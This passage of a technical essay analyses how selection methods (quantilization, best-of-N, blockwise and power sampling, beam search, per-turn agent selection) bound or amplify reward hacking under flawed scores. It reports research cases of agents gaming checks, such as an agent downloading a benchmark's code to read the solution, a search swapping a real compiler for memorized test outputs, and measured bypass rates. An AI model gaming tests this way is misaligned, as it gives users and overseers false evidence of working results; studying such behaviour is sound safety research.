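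A designer who foresees this can split the large position into five states, according to how long the agent has held it. The cap then applies directly to the dangerous condition and limits it to ten times the human share. A designer who doesn't know which histories matter would have to record all of them. With two choices at each step, there are about 10^30 possible histories after 100 steps, which makes the polynomial-time algorithm useless. The cap would then also limit how much more likely any history can become, restraining the agent as much as whole-plan selection does. The choice of states therefore determines where the design falls between the two methods, and it is in effect a guess about which harms are possible.

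Discounting also weakens the guarantee. At λ = 0.9, the first seven steps carry more than half of the weight. The agent that holds its large positions stays within its 8.1% cap on discounted time because it usually reaches them late. After 500 steps it is almost certain to be in a large position permanently, while the human traders hold large positions 1% of the time. The cap does little to limit what happens in later steps because they carry so little weight. The discount factor needs to be close enough to 1 to cover the whole period in which harm matters.

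### Estimating the ratio in larger tasks

The algorithm also needs a finite list of states with known transition probabilities. A designer can measure D by watching people work, but has to predict Q for a policy that nobody has yet run. When states are continuous, as for a robot's joint angles, no finite sample is enough to establish the highest ratio, because it may miss the tiny region where that ratio occurs.

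Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the highest ratio with an average that a neural network can estimate. Their measure, the χ² divergence, is the average of Q/D over the agent's own time, minus 1. A cap of 10 on the ratio keeps it at 9 or below, but a low χ² does not rule out a high ratio in some rarely visited state. They also assume something different about the hidden part of the goal. Instead of a non-negative penalty, they require the proxy reward and the true reward to have a positive correlation r under the base policy. If the proxy reward rises by g standard deviations, the true reward then rises by at least

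(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5. At χ² = 9, the proxy gain has to exceed 1.8 before the theorem guarantees any improvement at all.

They also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on changes in the action probabilities can provide a guarantee of this kind. A small change in these probabilities in one state may greatly raise the chance of reaching a bad state later. In one of their simulations, a policy doses insulin for diabetic patients, and its proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

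In this simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599. Training with the better of two penalties on action probabilities gave −73.4, which was no improvement on the base policy. Training with a χ² penalty on time spent in states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Results were weaker in a simulated pandemic, where the best penalty on time in states gave −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for training on the true reward.

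Traffic control was an exception. There the χ² penalty on states alone, the method closest to Kosoy's game, scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy's −2.28. The corresponding penalty on actions scored −1.29, and the penalty on states and actions together scored −1.15. Each penalty's score is for the weight that worked best for it. A designer without access to the true reward would find that weight harder to identify.

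To estimate the ratio, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's states from the base policy's. The higher the probability it assigns to a state having come from the agent, the higher the estimated ratio. This method doesn't need a list of states or transition probabilities, but the base policy supplies few examples of the rare states where a mistake would matter most. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reintroduces the adversary and trains the agent against a worst-case reward computed from estimated ratios. It proves convergence to a policy that no small adjustment improves, whereas the linear program finds the best policy.

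A more basic difficulty is that useful behaviour may be as unusual as harmful behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests, in four small grid worlds, whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and one that exploits the faulty reward. With one learning method and a χ² penalty, such a weight existed in all ten runs of one environment and in none of the runs of the other three. With another method, the share of successful runs ranged from 0% to 60%.

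A hard cap on the same measure would not prevent the failures. In those cases, an agent that exploits the reward in some runs and plays safe in the others scores at least as well as the good policy without straying further from the base policy. The experiment did not test a cap on the highest ratio, but such a cap cannot make an agent prefer good behaviour that looks as unusual as an exploit and scores lower.

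### Agents that have to learn the process

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can also make permanent mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One keeps the agent receiving a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state with no reward and no way out, which Kosoy calls a trap. If the agent can't tell in advance which action is which, no learning method does well in both possible environments.

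In 2018 she planned to use quantilization against traps as well as faulty rewards. If people rarely fall into a trap, an agent with a limited ratio will also rarely fall into it. She wanted to combine this with delegation, in which the agent hands some actions to a human adviser and learns by watching. The adviser would supply the base policy and would be allowed to make occasional fatal mistakes. In return, the agent would match only the best quantilizer, not the best possible policy, and would suffer an extra loss proportional to how often the adviser falls into traps.

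The 2019 paper includes delegation but not the fallible adviser. It assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. It also assumes that the true process is one of a finite number of candidates. The agent takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every candidate the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it delegates. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound on the agent's average loss per step falls to a tenth of its value, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

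This rule is safe only if the adviser never enters a trap. If the adviser enters one even once in a million choices, we can no longer infer that an action is safe because the adviser might take it. Quantilization was supposed to cover this case.

In a later sketch, she applies quantilization to short stretches of behaviour. The user regularly reports the chances of success and failure. The agent quantilizes the next stretch relative to what the user would have done, ranking the options by how optimistic the user will be at the end, then repeats this from the new situation. If the user acting alone would become corrupted, for example by manipulation, with probability ε during one stretch, the probability under the agent's behaviour is at most ε/q. These bounds add up over successive stretches instead of multiplying, provided that the user's own risk is equally low at the start of each one.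 With ε at one in a million and q = 0.1, the total risk over a hundred stretches is at most one in a thousand.

One critic objected that an agent could still pursue a distant goal through actions that each look acceptable. She replied that the agent has no distant goal, because in each stretch it aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that stretch. This meets the objection but relies heavily on the user's evaluations. She later added that the sketch was not entirely right.

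The earlier *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also left open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its threshold from experience, instead of using one that the designer sets in advance, as the paper's agent does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of Kosoy's research programme, lists traps among its open problems. The known efficient methods assume that the agent can undo every mistake. Without that assumption, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even when the agent has only a few candidate processes to choose between and none of them involves chance.

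## Sampling from a language model: whole answers, blocks and single tokens

Selection is easier with a language model than with a robot or a trading desk, because the state is the text so far, each action adds one token, and nothing else changes until someone reads the result. A designer can therefore easily draw complete answers from the base policy, score them and discard most of them. The designer can also select more often, among short blocks of text or single tokens. None of these methods changes the model's weights, unlike training on the selected answers.

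### Whole answers

Suppose that every possible answer to a prompt is rare and that no two have the same score. Give each answer a percentile u, the fraction of the base policy's answers that score lower. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N × u^(N−1). That density is also the factor by which best-of-N raises the probability of an answer at percentile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

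KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. Only the very best answers become N times as likely, so for large N the divergence is about 1 nat below ln N.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this figure, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model says yes or no with equal probability and yes scores higher, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when N is too small for the same answer to appear twice. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about 20 samples.

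Beirami and colleagues also analyse rewind-and-repeat, a method that draws answers until one reaches a fixed score. If the base policy reaches that score with probability q, this is exactly a q-quantilizer. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 has q = 0.25 and beats a fresh sample from the base policy 88% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Best-of-N is therefore better when the two methods have the same KL divergence, but the quantilizer is better when they have the same maximum probability ratio. The quantilizer with q = 0.25 has a maximum ratio of 4, so its cost bound is less than half that of best-of-10.

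Best-of-N can only return an answer that the base policy wrote. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the base policy produces the exploit and on the number of draws. Best-of-N can make any single answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, but these limits multiply when a trajectory contains several answers. In a conversation of 20 turns, best-of-4 on each turn can make a particular conversation up to 4^20, or about a trillion, times as likely.

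### Blocks

Best-of-N discards N − 1 finished answers, and a high score may require a very large N. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) select during generation instead. The base policy generates K candidate blocks of M tokens each, the method keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats from there until the answer ends. Because a block is only part of an answer, they train a second network, the prefix scorer, to predict the reward the answer would get if the base policy finished it from that point.

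The divergences of the blocks add up, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the total is at most the expected number of blocks times (ln K − (K − 1)/K). The expectation is over the answers that selection produces, so a score that favours long answers also increases the number of selections.

Suppose that K = 4 and the answer has 50 blocks. The model then writes 200 blocks, as much text as four whole answers.

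| Method | Text written, in whole answers | KL divergence, at most | Maximum ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 on whole answers | 4 | 0.64 nats | 4 |
| Best-of-4 on each of 50 blocks | 4 | 31.8 nats | 10^30 |
| Best-of-N on whole answers, with the same KL | 1.8 × 10^14 | 31.8 nats | 1.8 × 10^14 |

For the same amount of generated text, the cost bound rises from 4 with whole-answer selection to 10^30 with blockwise selection. Even at equal divergence, the blockwise bound is about 7 × 10^15 times weaker. Actual answers may stay well below these upper bounds. Selection changes little where the model would write nearly the same block every time, as in boilerplate code.

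Mudgal and colleagues kept the divergence below 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. At K = 4, this limit allows about 15 blocks. In their first experiment, the reward was the length of the reply, which avoids the problem of a flawed score. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 while generating far less text. Best-of-50 has a divergence of up to 2.9 nats, which corresponds to about three blocks at K = 6. The maximum ratio for three such blocks is 216, compared with 50 for best-of-50, so blockwise selection has a weaker bound on expected harm even in this experiment.

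Blockwise selection did not match best-of-K at the same divergence on two harder tasks, writing helpful and harmless replies and summarizing Reddit posts. A larger model judged the outputs in both. Selecting more often, in smaller blocks, saved computation but generally gave a lower win rate for a given divergence.

Comparisons at equal K can hide this. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 16-token blocks with K = 4 score higher than best-of-16 on whole answers of 256 tokens. The blockwise method makes 16 selections, so its divergence can reach 10.2 nats and its maximum ratio can reach 4 billion, compared with limits of 1.8 nats and 16 for best-of-16. One would expect much stronger optimization to produce a higher score.

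*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains the saving in computation with a simple model where the symbols of a text are independent and their rewards add up. The average reward per symbol of a long text hardly varies from sample to sample, so selecting among whole texts requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with length to achieve a given gain per symbol, while selecting each symbol separately does not. This is the square-root rule for repeated rounds, expressed in terms of computation.

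The same paper describes exponential reweighting, a selection rule that multiplies each probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales. This rule gives the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. When symbols are independent and rewards are additive, reweighting each symbol gives the same reward and divergence as reweighting the whole text. The results differ once early tokens change what can follow.

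### Single tokens

Lowering a model's temperature is the most familiar kind of token-level selection, and it uses no reward. It raises each next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours tokens that were already likely. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete text to the power α and rescales once. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent, and prove that they differ.

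Suppose α is 2 and the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has only one.

| First token | Weight when squaring each token | Weight when squaring whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6² = 0.36 | 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 |
| B | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Resulting choice | A, with 69% | B, with 82% |

Squaring the probability of each token makes A more likely, but squaring the probabilities of whole texts makes it much less likely. Changing the temperature can't make the two methods match, because applying any α above 1 per token makes A more likely as the first token. Per-step selection can therefore move a model further than whole-trajectory selection does, and can also move it in the opposite direction.

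The difference comes from the rescaling. After A, the ten squared probabilities add up to only 0.1, and token-level sampling scales them back up to 1. Whole-text sampling skips this step, so the texts that begin with A keep their lower total weight. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree only if the product of these rescaling factors is the same for every text, which is rare in a real model.

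Sampling whole texts exactly, one token at a time, requires weighting each candidate token by the sum of the powered probabilities of everything that could follow it. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the formula for this sum. The sum has the same role as h, the chance of finishing with a top plan, had in the whole-plan quantilizer, and it is just as impractical to compute.

Karan and Du approximate it by revision. Their method generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is under the base policy. It makes ten such attempts before moving to the next block. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead samples tokens from a distribution that is easy to sample from, and uses a weight at every step to correct for the difference between that distribution and the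 target.

Karan and Du tested their sampler with α = 4. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature at each token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
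| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling beat low temperature on all three tests, though either kind of sharpening gave most of the gain over the base policy. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. With another model, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling on a test of general helpfulness. The score here is the model's own confidence, a flawed proxy for correctness. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines why power sampling can fail.

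Applying power sampling to whole texts does not make it mild. Suppose a text consists of 100 independent choices, each between a 60% option and a 40% option. At α = 4, the probability of the likelier option rises to 83.5% in each choice, so the single most probable text becomes about 2 × 10^14 times as likely. Token-level sharpening gives the same result because the choices are independent. Best-of-4 could make that text at most four times as likely. The whole-plan quantilizer's safety comes from a fixed cap on how many times as likely any plan can become, and a fixed exponent provides no such cap.

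A similar gap appears when a reward guides the choice of tokens. Mudgal and colleagues' token-level method multiplies each token's probability by e^(λ × forecast reward). Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while token B leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their forecast rewards are equal, so this method doesn't change the odds between them. If A and B start out equally likely, exponential reweighting of whole answers at λ = 4 would raise B's probability from 50% to 79%, because it averages e^(λ × reward) over the possible endings, and the ending with a reward of 1 contributes most of B's average. The token-level method is more cautious in this case, since reweighting whole answers favours openings that might lead to an extreme score, which is where a flawed score is often least reliable.

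### Choosing N when the score is flawed

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true quality best-of-N can guarantee with an imperfect reward model. They assume that the model's typical error (the root mean square) is ε on answers from the base policy. A second quantity, C, measures how rare good answers are. If the ideal policy would pick evenly from the best 1% of answers, C is 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most about

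C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows as selection finds answers that the reward model overrates.

The second term follows from applying the quantilizer's cost bound to the squared error. The squared error averages ε² under the base policy, so it averages at most Nε² under best-of-N, and the typical error is at most √N ε.

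Even at the best N, which balances the two terms, reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound on the shortfall only by a factor of about 100. Huang and colleagues prove that this limit is inherent to best-of-N and offer an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, whose shortfall falls by the full factor of 1,000. It sets a cutoff score and accepts answers with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. A parameter β controls how selective the algorithm is. For small β, the maximum ratio stays at or below about 1/β however many samples the algorithm draws, so extra computation cannot keep strengthening the selection. The best β depends on C and ε, which a designer may not know.

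Best-of-N does nearly as well when the ideal policy has a limited maximum ratio, for example when the aim is to match the best 1% of answers by true quality. That may explain the mixed experimental results. With 8,192 samples from the model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a strong reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for each task without tuning N.

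Another approach is to find the best N by measurement. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that average true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, locates the peak from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It assumes that the proxy scores have no ties, so that they convert to evenly spread percentiles, and that true scores are available for the set, perhaps from a slower and better reward model.

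They also study soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and then picks one at random, with a temperature setting how strongly it favours high scores. In one test they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, it was best to ignore the proxy and use the base policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise finds that each N has an optimal temperature if the proxy is flawed, and that ordinary best-of-N is better if the proxy is accurate.

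Calibration works for errors common enough to appear in the sample. A harmful answer that the base policy gives once in a million would probably be missing from 60,000 answers, so it would not affect the estimated peak. Soft best-of-N still cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several reward models with calibrated weights and also adjusts the base policy's temperature. It reports better robustness to flawed rewards. Because the temperature is adjusted, any cost bound for the selection step is relative to the adjusted model, which may already be far from the original.

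### Hedging block by block

The guarantees of Huang and colleagues and of Khalaf and colleagues apply to whole answers. In blockwise selection, the maximum ratio is K to the power of the number of blocks, and this replaces N in the error term ε√N. For K = 4 and 50 blocks, the error term is about 10^15 × ε, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

The bound becomes more useful if we assume that the prefix scorer's typical error is at most ε after every possible beginning, including those the base policy would almost never write. Choosing the best of K blocks then lowers expected true reward by at most (1 + √K)ε compared with letting the base policy write the block. These losses add up across blocks instead of multiplying, so with K = 4 the total over 50 blocks is at most 150ε, compared with at most 3ε for best-of-4 on whole answers. If ε is 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to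 1, the blockwise bound is 1.5, which still allows a loss as large as the whole scale.

The assumption is also hard to satisfy. A scorer trained on the base policy's answers has had little training data on beginnings that only heavy selection produces. Scores for partial answers are also less accurate to start with. In tests by Mudgal and colleagues, their prefix scorer agreed with human preferences between complete replies 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that occasionally erasing and rewriting tokens, which is a form of search over partial solutions, can prevent such errors from building up under a specific model of the errors.

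*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-N that eliminates reward hacking in theory, but leaves open whether similar guarantees hold when earlier results influence what to sample next, as they do with blocks. The single-peak theorem of Khalaf and colleagues does not cover blocks either, because the spread of scores depends on how the answer begins. A designer can still try several values of K and block sizes, measure the true quality of the finished answers and keep the best setting. This requires more sampling than tuning best-of-N, because each setting needs new answers, whereas one batch of scored answers is enough to estimate the result of best-of-N for every smaller N.

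## Step-by-step search over reasoning and agent actions

A language model solves a mathematics problem or operates a computer through a series of reasoning steps or actions. A search procedure can generate several candidates for the next step, score them, keep the highest-scoring and continue from there. This is another case of per-step selection, so errors in the score can compound. Whether they do in practice depends on the scorer, the number of candidates and the number of steps.

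### Beam search with a flawed scorer

The scorer is usually a process reward model, a learned model that rates partial solutions. Some estimate whether the latest step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the partial solution will lead to the right answer.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes beam search, the most common procedure. The language model writes K candidate first steps, and the search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores. The model then writes K/b continuations of each, which brings the number of candidates back to K. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

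Suppose that each step is sound, a plain mistake or a bluff, meaning a confident sentence that skips the hard part. The scorer gives sound steps 0.8 and mistakes 0.3, but it wrongly gives bluffs 0.9. A partial solution's score is the average over its steps. With K = 4 and b = 2, a search might go like this:

| Depth | Candidates and their scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bluff (0.90), sound (0.80), sound (0.80), mistake (0.30) | bluff; sound |
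| 2 | bluff, sound (0.85); bluff, sound (0.85); sound, sound (0.80); sound, mistake (0.55) | both that begin with the bluff |
| 3 | bluff, sound, bluff (0.87); bluff, sound, sound (0.83); bluff, sound, sound (0.83); bluff, sound, mistake (0.67) | bluff, sound, bluff; one bluff, sound, sound |

The bluff scores high enough to be kept at depth 1. At depth 2, its score advantage carries over to its continuations, which displace the last fully sound solution. At depth 3, the scorer makes the same error again, and a solution with two bluffs ranks first.

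The effect of a larger search is easiest to calculate when the search keeps only one candidate per step. Suppose the base policy writes a sound step 70% of the time, a mistake 25% of the time and a bluff 5% of the time, and a right answer takes five sound steps. The search keeps a sound step with probability 0.95^K − 0.25^K, which is the chance that the K candidates include no bluff and are not all mistakes. The table compares this search with best-of-K on whole solutions, which uses the same scorer and the same amount of text.

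| K | Right answers, selecting each step | Right answers, selecting whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 42% | 28% |
| 4 | 35% | 41% |
| 8 | 13% | 45% |
| 16 | 2% | 30% |

Step-by-step search does far better than selecting whole solutions at K = 2, but far worse from K = 8. Selecting whole solutions also fails eventually, but later. The difference is larger still for extreme outcomes. At K = 16, step-by-step search produces a solution made entirely of bluffs 5.5% of the time, which is 176,000 times the base policy's rate. Best-of-16 can raise the base policy's rate at most 16-fold.

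Wider beams fall between the two methods. If the search keeps b partial solutions at each step, each one gets K/b continuations, so over T steps the search can make a given solution at most K × (K/b)^(T−1) times as likely as under the base policy. For K = 16 and five steps, the limit is about a million if the search keeps one candidate at each step, 4,096 if it keeps four, and 16 if it keeps all 16.

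### Experiments on mathematical reasoning

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a similar crossover in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, which tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems. Beam search was well ahead of best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. They also sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, accuracy fell with more beam search but not with more best-of-N sampling. Beam search was consistently better on the next two levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest.

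Their explanation is that a model already gets many easy problems right, so further search mostly amplifies features that the scorer wrongly rewards. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. Lookahead search, which simulates a few further steps before scoring, generally did worst for the same budget, partly because the simulations use up the budget.

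Yu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models with two kinds of scorer, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. On school mathematics, search with a process reward model was more than 20% ahead of independent sampling when each method produced one solution. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and search was about 5% behind at 32. On competition mathematics, it was nearly 30% behind at 32. When estimates of eventual success guided the search, they found that 77% to 89% of failures occurred because the scorer had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

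This measure favours independent sampling because it depends on the variety of the answers and ignores the problem of choosing one. It suits tasks where a separate check can identify a right answer. The comparison with best-of-N is more relevant to a user who needs a single answer, and results there are mixed. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search failed to beat best-of-N despite using more compute, and that the scores became less reliable as solutions got longer.

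Studies from 2026 show less damage from larger searches. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search with three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, changing only the scorer. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, keeping four partial solutions and choosing among 16 candidates at each step gave one model no benefit and lowered the others' accuracy by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points. With a process reward model, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Their process reward model came from the same project as Yu and colleagues' training data, so a better scorer may not explain the more favourable result. They stopped at a beam width of four because wider searches took too much compute, so they would have missed any decline at larger widths.

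They offer a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the quality gap between the right candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the typical size of the scorer's random error. If σ is half of Δ, the formula gives about 8 candidates. If σ is a quarter of Δ, it gives nearly 3,000, so a better scorer is worth much more than a wider search. Beyond n, the best score among the wrong candidates is expected to exceed the right candidate's score.

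However, the formula does not show that search becomes harmful at that point. If every candidate's score has the same kind of random error, the right candidate is still more likely to win than any other single candidate, and selection does at least as well as choosing at random. Search does worse than random choice only if the scorer consistently rates certain wrong steps too highly, as it does with bluffs in the example. The losses with the confidence score suggest errors of this kind.

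In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove that the risk of losing every viable solution accumulates with search depth. If that risk is at least 5% at each step, the search has at most a 36% chance of still having a viable solution after 20 steps. An unguided solution must also stay viable at every step, so the theorem alone does not show that guided search is worse.

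Their experiments partly contradict the earlier pattern. They ran ordinary step-level beam search with two small models on four sets of problems, and raising the budget from 16 to 64 improved accuracy in all eight combinations. At 16, beam search trailed best-of-N in six combinations, but at 64 it was ahead in all four Phi-3.5-mini combinations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise found that larger budgets helped in every setting when a language model scored partial answers using a written rubric, though it tested at most 20 candidates per step. In one setting, beam search did worse than simply generating an answer.

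More search is therefore not always harmful, and the point at which it becomes so depends on the problem, the model and the scorer. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared strategies on eight models. No strategy was best throughout, but results rose steadily with the compute budget when the best strategy was chosen each time. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a well-matched search let a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on competition mathematics. All these studies measure average accuracy, not the rare, serious harms that are the main concern of the cost bound.

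### Choosing an agent's next action

An agent's steps are actions such as running a command or editing a file. Choosing among whole runs would require a separate copy of the environment for each attempt, which is impractical when the agent works on a user's own computer. A system can instead generate several possible actions at each turn and execute only one.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested this on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. One language model proposed four or eight actions per turn, and a stronger model picked the one most likely to make genuine progress. They ran each task four times in every setting. This table averages the results for two selecting models:

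| Model proposing actions | One action per turn | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, tasks passed | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| K2-Horizon, turns per run | 69.5 | 41 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6, tasks passed | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6, turns per run | 64.9 | 40 | 34 |

Choosing among eight actions at each of 34 turns can make a particular run up to about 10^30 times as likely, but the researchers found no increase in cheating. An AI judge examined all 2,300 passing runs for tricks such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It flagged 0.9% of the runs without selection and 0.7% of the runs with it, and it flagged fewer runs with eight candidates than with four.

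This is good evidence that per-turn selection can stay far below its theoretical limit. The selecting model never saw the hidden tests and judged actions by their apparent purpose, and the proposing models rarely cheated to begin with. It is weaker evidence about very rare harms, because 13 flagged runs are too few to reveal a small change.

One of those 13 runs shows how compounding can happen. The task was ambiguous, and the selecting model picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking actions that brought the agent closer to the code, until the agent had downloaded it and read the solution.

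A coordinator can also select among larger pieces of work. If it divides a project into six stages, asks four sub-agents to attempt each stage and always keeps the best attempt, the maximum ratio for the finished project is 4^6, or 4,096. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied systems of this kind on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. In these systems, an inner agent repeatedly extended a program, and an outer search decided which version to build on.

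The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. In one run, AIDE, a search method that builds on the most promising version so far, produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then discarded the compiler for a 2,900-line table of memorized outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

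More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden results, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. But the outer search is not the only cause, since the agent Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods, including one that refines a single program and never chooses between versions. Deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, which may reflect limited skill as much as selection.

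### The length of agent runs and the rate of exploits

In Bhandari and colleagues' terminal tasks, an agent without selection took 65 to 70 turns and wrote 50,000 to 72,000 tokens, with a time limit of eight hours.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 much larger projects, such as rewriting the Kubernetes software in another programming language, with time limits of two to ten hours. Runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. Nearly all of these were tokens the model reread at each call. The models wrote about 0.5% of the total, or roughly 150,000 tokens per run.

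The benchmark lists a median of 2,347 steps, and 824 steps for the terminal tasks. The latter is far above the 65 to 70 turns in Bhandari and colleagues, so the benchmark's steps are not comparable to their turns. Over 2,347 steps, choosing the better of two actions each time allows a maximum ratio of about 10^706. To keep that ratio at 10, the agent could discard only the worst 0.1% of its options at each step.

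On these long projects, agents often tried to exploit the checks even without an outer search. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempted exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that bypassed a check. Among models with 200 runs each, the bypass rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. A model's tendencies may therefore matter more than the length of the run.

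Exploitation is more common in longer tasks, but length is not the only thing that changes. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and larger programs also have more features that must work together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found higher exploit rates as it extended chains of linked tasks from two to seven, with a sharp jump at five. The fifth task was the first that agents could not check for themselves, which may explain the jump better than length does.

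In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games while remembering the earlier ones, and could win by exploiting a flaw. Two models never used the flaw in this setting. Three others often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once they almost always used it again. If a search selects one exploit early in a run, the agent can therefore start proposing exploits often, even without further selection.

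### When an exact checker solves the problem

Many tasks have exact scorers, so one could argue that these problems all come from using learned ones. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so no amount of search can make it accept an invalid proof. If an exact checker replaces the flawed scorer in the five-step example, drawing 16 whole solutions gives a 95% chance of finding a right answer, up from 30%.

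This helps fully only if the checker judges finished work. If the flawed scorer still chooses every step, the one solution that reaches the checker is right only 2% of the time. The checker then rejects nearly all the search's results, which wastes effort but doesn't let an error through. With independent samples and an exact final check, more search can only raise the chance of finding a correct solution.

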